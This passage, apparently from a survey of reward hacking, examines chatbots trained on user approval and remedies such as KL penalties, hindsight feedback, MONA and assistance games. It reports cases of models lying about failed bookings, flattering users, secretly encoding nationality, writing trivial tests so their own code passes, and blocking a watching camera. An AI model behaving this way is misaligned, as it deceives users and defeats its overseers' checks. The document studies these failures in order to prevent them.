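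Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the untrained model's, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to the simulated audience's 55.9%. Misrepresentation can explain very little of this gain. The share of misleading pitches rose by 0.32 percentage points, so even if every additional misleading pitch had won its comparison instead of half of them, the win rate would have risen by only 0.16 points. Vaguer exaggeration that the check didn't count may have contributed more. In these experiments, dishonesty looks more like a side effect of writing persuasively than the main reason the pitches won.

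### Newer models and companies' own findings

The models in these experiments were small or old by current standards, and none had more than 27 billion parameters. A more capable model can probably recognise a gameable user from fewer cues. It can also earn more approval honestly, as the model with access to the full texts did when its accuracy rose to 72%. But users will still prefer a successful booking to a failed one, however capable the model is, so it will have an incentive to hide failures unless the reward detects them.

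Companies' own reports support part of this account. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update and the needless farewells from Meta's chatbot show that deployed models can shift towards whatever users approve of. But those cases involved flattery and tone, and don't show that a model had learned to single out susceptible people.

Researchers now measure manipulation by newer models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) extends tests first published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro to participants in the United States, Britain and India. Participants talk with a model about public policy, finance and health, and some of their decisions have real stakes. The study separately measures how often the model uses manipulative techniques and how much people's beliefs and decisions change. Training a model on approval could make it manipulate more often or more effectively.

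## Ways to make the reward harder to exploit

A chatbot learns to lie for a thumbs-up when lying earns more reward than honesty. Designers can try to change that by keeping the policy close to an earlier model, by rewarding something harder to fake, or by giving the agent no credit for what it gains by influencing people.

### The KL penalty

The usual precaution for language models is a KL penalty, which Jaques and colleagues used to keep offline learning from drifting into nonsense. The name comes from Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a request $x$ and possible replies $y$, training maximises

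$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. *EXACT* (2026) derives the best policy by setting the derivative for each reply to zero, with a constant $\lambda$ that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

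$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ rescales the total to 1. Each reply starts from its old probability, which training multiplies by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. As $\beta$ approaches 0, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring replies that the reference policy could already produce.

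Suppose the booking tool has failed, and the reference policy lies about it 1% of the time. A lie earns a reward of 1 and honesty earns 0. The best policy then lies this often:

| $\beta$ | Factor for the lie, $e^{1/\beta}$ | Probability of lying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

A fivefold change in $\beta$ turns an occasional lie into an almost certain one. The designer would need to know how much reward the lie earns to choose $\beta$ safely, but could then correct the reward instead. The penalty holds back good behaviour just as much, so an unusually helpful reply with a prior probability of 1% and a reward of 1 would follow the same table. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, object that distance from the old policy is not directly connected to how dangerous an action is.

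The penalty gives less protection against habits the reference policy already has. If the reference policy flatters users 30% of the time and flattery earns 1 point more than candour, the trained policy will flatter them 76% of the time even at $\beta = 0.5$. The penalty also doesn't prevent the policy from targeting particular users, because the solution applies to each request separately. At $\beta = 0.1$, a chatbot could lie almost every time to the 2% of users who reward it for lying. The divergence would be about 4.6 for those users but only 0.09 on average, so a developer who monitored the average would see little change.

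Some developers periodically reset the reference policy to the latest version and continue training, which can also weaken the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best policy after $i$ rounds with penalty $\beta$ is the same as after one round with penalty $\beta/i$. Five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ would therefore raise the probability of the lie from 1% to 99.6%. However, resets improved three of the four models that the researchers trained to summarise Reddit posts. They attribute this to the way training proceeds, which the formula for the best policy leaves out.

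Ackermann and colleagues also measured the penalty's effect under a reliable and an unreliable reward. They trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems. In one version, a program compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, a small language model judged the reply, given the correct answer. The table gives accuracy on new problems.

| Training | Program checks, 0.5B model | Program checks, 1.5B model | Model judges, 0.5B model | Model judges, 1.5B model |
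|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a KL penalty, the larger model's accuracy collapsed under the model judge. The replies filled up with brackets and invented tags that caused the judge to make mistakes. The penalty prevented the collapse, but it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 8 points when the reward was reliable. That loss helps explain why several recent developers have dropped the penalty for tasks that a program can check.

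Gradient regularisation, the researchers' own proposal, replaces the distance from the old model with a different cost:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_\phi J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

$J$ is the average reward, $\phi$ denotes the policy's parameters, and $\gamma$ here is the strength of the penalty. The gradient $\nabla_\phi J$ is large where a small change in the policy would change the reward a lot. The method relies on hacks often being narrow peaks in the reward. For example, a judge overrates one odd format but not a slightly different one. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the method could fail if a wrong behaviour earns high reward across a broad region. This may well happen with people, since someone who enjoys flattery probably enjoys it in many wordings.

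A KL penalty can fail even when the policy stays very close to the reference. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove this for rewards with heavy-tailed errors, where the probability of an error falls more slowly than any exponential as the error grows. Suppose a faulty reward model gives 10,000 points to any reply containing a certain phrase, which the reference policy uses in one reply in a million. A policy that uses the phrase in one reply in a thousand gains about 10 points on average, at a KL divergence of only about 0.006, without having to improve at anything else.

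Capping the reward prevents this. If a thumbs-up is worth at most 1, the same trick gains at most 0.001. Kwa and colleagues also found that the scores of two open reward models looked light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models scored too highly. Using the best result in 1% of replies would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, and the divergence would have been above 13. But a cap doesn't stop ordinary lies like the one in the first table, which was worth only 1 point.

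### Weighted sums and conditions

Designers often add a second reward to counter the faults of the first. Let $h$ be 1 if the booking assistant's reply is honest and 0 if it isn't, and let $a$ be the customer's approval. A weighted sum is

$$R_{\text{sum}} = w\,h + (1-w)\,a$$

Suppose customers approve of a false confirmation 90% of the time and of an honest report of failure 20% of the time. Honesty then earns $w + 0.2(1-w)$ on average and the lie earns $0.9(1-w)$, so lying earns more whenever $w$ is below about 0.41. Any fixed weight determines how much extra approval a lie needs to earn more than honesty. Meta's chatbot learned from a weighted sum of this kind, and a higher weight on hearts made it somewhat less helpful.

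A condition that the agent must meet first works differently:

$$R_{\text{gate}} = h \times a$$

The lie now earns a reward of 0, however much the customer likes it, while the honest reply still earns 0.2. τ-bench multiplies its two checks in this way, and Han and colleagues similarly proposed counting hearts only for helpful replies.

The gate depends on how reliably its check catches lies. If the check misses a share $m$ of them, a lie earns $0.9m$ on average, which is more than honesty earns once $m$ exceeds 22%. The filters in Williams and colleagues' experiments often missed evasive replies about failed bookings. A strict gate can also stall learning: if every early attempt fails the check, they all earn 0, and the agent has nothing to learn from. A weighted sum still gives more reward to the failures that came closer.

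Another option is to limit how often the agent may break the rule:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[a] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[1-h] \le c$$

A common way to enforce a limit $c$ on the share of lies is to train with the reward $a - \lambda(1-h)$, raising $\lambda$ while the share is above $c$ and lowering it when the share is below. This is still a weighted sum, but the designer chooses a tolerable rate of lying and training finds the weight. The limit applies only to the average across users. With $c$ at 1%, the agent could lie to half of a 2% minority of gameable users and never to anyone else. To prevent this, the designer would need a separate limit for each group and would have to know which groups to protect.

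Adding rewards together can cause problems even when each one is sound. Ackermann and colleagues used an exact check that gave one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. Without regularisation, the smaller model over-optimised for format, which was easier to learn. Gradient regularisation raised its accuracy from 52.1% to 56.2%, though its formatting became slightly worse.

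The average over all tasks is also a sum, so it can rise when a model improves on easy tasks and gets worse on hard ones. In a second experiment, on harder maths problems, the researchers grouped questions by how often the model solved them before training. Without regularisation, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9% between steps 250 and 1,000, while accuracy on questions the model had initially solved 20–40% of the time fell from 39.0% to 37.6%. A booking assistant might likewise get better at simple requests and worse with customers who need more help. A constraint on its success rate with those customers would protect them more directly than a higher overall average.

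### Calibrated and held-out simulators

Penalties and gates don't correct a simulated customer who accepts wrong answers. In *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, Wang and colleagues describe prompted simulators that accepted wrong answers or revealed the correct one too early. To fix this, they calibrate the simulator before the agent trains with it.

The simulator learns by imitation. It sees the task $x$, the correct result $y^*$, the conversation so far $h_t$ and the agent's latest reply $a_t$, and training makes the recorded user's next message $u_t$ more probable by minimising

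$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi^{\text{sim}}_\phi(u_t \mid x, y^*, h_t, a_t)\right]$$

The simulator learns to produce only the user's messages, not the assistant's. The researchers then freeze it and train the agent on whole conversations of up to seven rounds, rewarding it only at the end of each one. Calibration takes less than an hour on eight processors for each task.

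Agents trained with the calibrated simulator scored best in both document editing and maths tutoring. In editing, calibration also cut the average conversation from 4,000 tokens to 2,270. But their lead over agents trained on fixed logs in editing, and over agents trained with the basic simulator in maths, was small compared with the variation between runs.

The "recorded users" were a larger language model, Qwen3-235B, which also played the user in the final tests and judged the maths answers. The calibrated simulator had therefore learned to imitate the test user, which gave its agent an advantage that might not carry over to people. The experiments show that an agent does better when its training partner resembles its test partner, but they don't test whether calibration on real conversations would help as much with real customers. Training was also short, at 10 steps for maths and 20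 for editing, so the agents had limited time to find the calibrated simulator's weaknesses.

Designers can also train with several simulators and keep others back for testing. Suppose a plain question leads to the right booking with 60% of the customers played by each of three simulators. A confident summary gets 90%, 90% and 40%, because two of the simulators respond by reciting their hidden goals. The summary's average is 73%, so training on the average still favours it. Training for the worst case would not:

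$$\max_\pi \min_k J_k(\pi)$$

Here $J_k$ is the average reward with simulator $k$. The summary's worst result is 40%, so this method favors the plain question. The method works only if at least one simulator lacks the fault. A bad simulator, such as one whose customer is merely confused and impossible to serve, would also dominate training. A more random simulator adds some variety with fewer resources, as Zeng and colleagues' experiment suggests, but it keeps the same underlying model.

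The held-out simulators should come from other model families or from data on real users, because simulators with a common origin tend to share faults. Developers also have to limit how often they use these simulators, because repeatedly selecting agents by their test scores makes the test part of the training. If they compare 20 equally good versions of an agent, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest-scoring one will look about 5.6 points better than it is, on average.

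Even good and varied simulators leave the tricks that also work on people.

### Feedback after the consequences

Customers who book a flight through a chat know more when they rate it at the airport than at the end of the chat. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses this to reduce the reward for false promises. It simulates what happens after the conversation and shows the result to the evaluator before asking for a judgement.

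Let $U(s)$ be how well things turn out for the user if the true situation is $s$. An immediate rating reflects the user's belief $b$ about the situation, whereas hindsight uses a prediction $P$ from a separate model of the world:

$$V_{\text{immediate}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)] \qquad\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)]$$

The agent can raise the first value by making the user too optimistic, but it can't raise the second that way as long as the designers keep the conversation out of the world model's input. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model is inaccurate, because the agent's words don't affect the model's errors.

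In the booking example, a false confirmation raised the agent's expected reward as long as the chance $d$ that the customer found out before rating was below 78%. Giving the evaluator hindsight raises $d$, and if the evaluator always learns that no flight exists, the agent gains nothing by lying.

Liang and colleagues tested the method mainly in a simulated shop, with a language model as both evaluator and world model. Only the assistant could see the features of the three products. The shopper's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that lacked the required feature, and, for a suitable purchase, the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $400 when $300 would have been enough therefore scored 0.75. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. In one example, a shopper wanted an 8K television,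 but none of the products had 8K resolution. The assistant trained on immediate feedback said that two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said that none qualified.

The researchers then recruited 200 people and assigned each to one of the two assistants. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then rated their assistant. After buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, everyone rated their assistant again. Buyers could also return the product, which the researchers counted as regret.

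| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, 1 to 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility, −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the second assistant. The differences in the other three rows were highly significant. This is unusually direct evidence that a remedy developed with simulated feedback can help people, although the participants followed assigned shopping requirements, chose between prepared questions and received prepared replies.

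The shop is also a favourable case for hindsight, because the buyer finds out that the feature is missing and still wants it. Advice about careers or health may take years to prove wrong, and Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture such consequences. The evaluator still sees the conversation, so a charming assistant might get a better rating for the same result. Hindsight also doesn't help if the agent has changed what the person wants, as when the system turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist and he is pleased with the outcome.

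### MONA

Outcomes are a poor basis for reward if the agent can rig them. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues distinguish single-step hacks, such as a flattering reply, from multi-step hacks, in which an early step sets up a later one. For instance, an assistant might spend several messages lowering a customer's expectations and then get a thumbs-up for an expensive flight.

Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), removes the reward for such preparation. An ordinary agent picks the action with the best total of present and future reward. An agent trained with MONA maximises only

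$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. With a short horizon alone, the booking assistant would have no reason to ask about travel dates. With MONA, the overseer can reward the question because its purpose is obvious. Messages that lower expectations earn nothing unless the overseer also thinks they will help.

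The researchers tested MONA in three settings built to tempt the agent:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, earning most of its reward for passing its own tests. With ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests and poor programs. With MONA, it earned less reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.
- A model summarised a loan application without mentioning nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while a simpler rule based on cash flow was right 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. With MONA, changing the nationality had no effect on its decisions.
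- An agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. With a long horizon, it blocked the camera with one box and then scored with both. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

Both kinds of training used the same rewards at each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions, so the results support the claim that long-term credit caused the hacks. But the two language tasks had only two steps, and the researchers chose all three settings because they invite hacking.

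How much MONA reduces performance depends on the overseer. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible policy if the approval reflects perfect foresight. If the approval reflects an expert's expected results, the agent does at least as well as the expert. But the agent can't learn a good plan that the overseer doesn't understand. They give the example of a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The move baffled leading players and turned out to be brilliant. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, for which they prefer better monitoring. They present it as preparation for agents with strongly superhuman abilities.

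MONA doesn't stop sycophancy or false booking confirmations, since either can earn approval in one step. It also doesn't work if the approval depends on results. In another loan test, the researchers set $r^A$ by running a fixed copy of the decision-maker on each summary and scoring its decision. The agent learned to influence that copy through the tone of the summary, and nationality again affected the decisions.

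Liang and colleagues want evaluators to judge in hindsight, after seeing the outcome, because an agent can corrupt their predictions, whereas Farquhar, Varma and colleagues want evaluators to predict because an agent can reach a good-looking outcome by a route nobody understands. The choice depends on whether the agent can more easily manipulate the evaluator's prediction or the outcome. The booking assistant can easily mislead a customer during a chat but can't change whether the flight exists, so hindsight suits it better. An agent that writes the tests for its own work has more control over the outcome than over a careful reviewer, so prediction suits it better.

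### Path-specific objectives

A designer can let the agent plan far ahead, rather than shortening its horizon, but keep it from planning to gain reward by influencing the person. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) divides the state into an ordinary part $S$ and a delicate part $Z$. Something is delicate if it is hard to say what would be good for it and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm. One of the paper's examples is a person's political beliefs.

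The agent then evaluates an action $a$ as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under a default action $\bar{a}$:

$$\max_a\; \mathbb{E}\left[U(S_a, Z_{\bar{a}})\right]$$

Suppose the customer's view of a fair price is delicate. She would approve of a \$380 flight 20% of the time without the assistant's praise and 90% of the time with it. The assistant gets only 0.2 for the flight, because the calculation uses the opinion she would have had without the praise. A search that finds a flight for less than \$300 changes the ordinary part of the state, so it earns full credit.

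The researchers illustrate the loss of reward with an agent on its way to an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point, because the ice cream melts. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and earns 10. An agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate and takes the long path for 1 point. It still responds to where the person is, and takes the short path if they fall in by accident. Measured by the stated reward, the restricted agent performs 90% worse. If the designer would have deducted 11 points for the push, the ordinary agent's true result is −1 and the restricted agent's is 1.

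Path-specific objectives had much smaller drawbacks in a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but allowed the system to build loyalty. The objectives slowed the change in preferences without noticeably reducing the accuracy of recommendations, and added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still shifted because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed them.

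The method removes the agent's incentive to influence the delicate part of the state, but the agent's actions can still affect it as a side effect. The method therefore requires that part to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. This may be reasonable for firmly held political views, but less so for a lonely user's attachment to a chatbot, which could grow even if the agent has no incentive to encourage it.

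The calculation also requires $Z_{\bar{a}}$, the opinion the customer would have had in a conversation that never took place. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't reveal these effects in general, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions. If the model of the person is inaccurate, the agent might still get credit for persuasion. The restriction also blocks good influence along with bad. For example, an assistant gets no credit for clearing up a customer's misunderstanding if her understanding counts as delicate.

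### Assistance games

In all these methods, the agent still maximises a number that the designer has chosen. An assistance game instead makes the agent uncertain about the goal. The person and the agent share the same reward $R_\theta$, but only the person knows $\theta$, which describes what she wants. The agent treats her behaviour as evidence and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{behaviour} \mid \theta)\,P(\theta)$$

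This changes how much evidence a thumbs-up provides. Suppose the assistant falsely says that it has booked the flight. The customer can't tell whether she has what she wants, so she would press thumbs-up 90% of the time either way, and the rating doesn't change the agent's beliefs about whether she has it. An agent that understood this would gain nothing by lying to get the rating.

Uncertainty also gives the agent a reason to ask what the person wants. Suppose the customer has objected to the \$380 flight, the assistant has praised it three times, and she finally says "Fine, book it." Before this reply, the assistant considers it equally likely that she does or doesn't want the flight. Booking is worth 1 if she wants it and −1 if she doesn't, and not booking is worth 0. Offering her time to think would reveal what she wants but reduce the reward by 0.2. The assistant should make that offer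 rather than book immediately if, after her reply, it still sees more than a 20% chance that she doesn't want the flight.

| Assistant's model of the customer | "Fine" if she wants it | "Fine" if she doesn't | Chance that she doesn't want it | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People say what they mean | 80% | 10% | 11% | Book |
| People give in under pressure | 80% | 70% | 47% | Offer time to think |

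If the second model is right, an agent using the first will confidently book a flight that the customer has almost an even chance of not wanting. More data make this worse. After three such replies that the agent treats as independent, the probability that she wants the flight is 99.8% under the first model but 60% under the second. The main objection to assistance games is therefore that the agent's caution depends on its uncertainty, which a wrong model of the person can remove without making the agent right. Pressuring the customer then becomes rewarding again, because the agent takes her giving in as evidence that she wants the flight.

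Designers would have to learn the model of the person from data, and the data have the same gaps that make simulated users unrealistic. The agent's caution also leads it to ask extra questions, and planning becomes harder because the agent has to consider what it might learn about the goal as well as what will happen.

Another problem is that $\theta$ may change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. An agent that assumes she has one lasting goal has to treat one of these requests as a mistake. It might also have learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her of them, and then take her satisfaction as evidence that she had wanted unhealthy food all along. To avoid that error, the agent would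 have to model its own effect on her, and someone would still have to decide which of her wishes it should serve.
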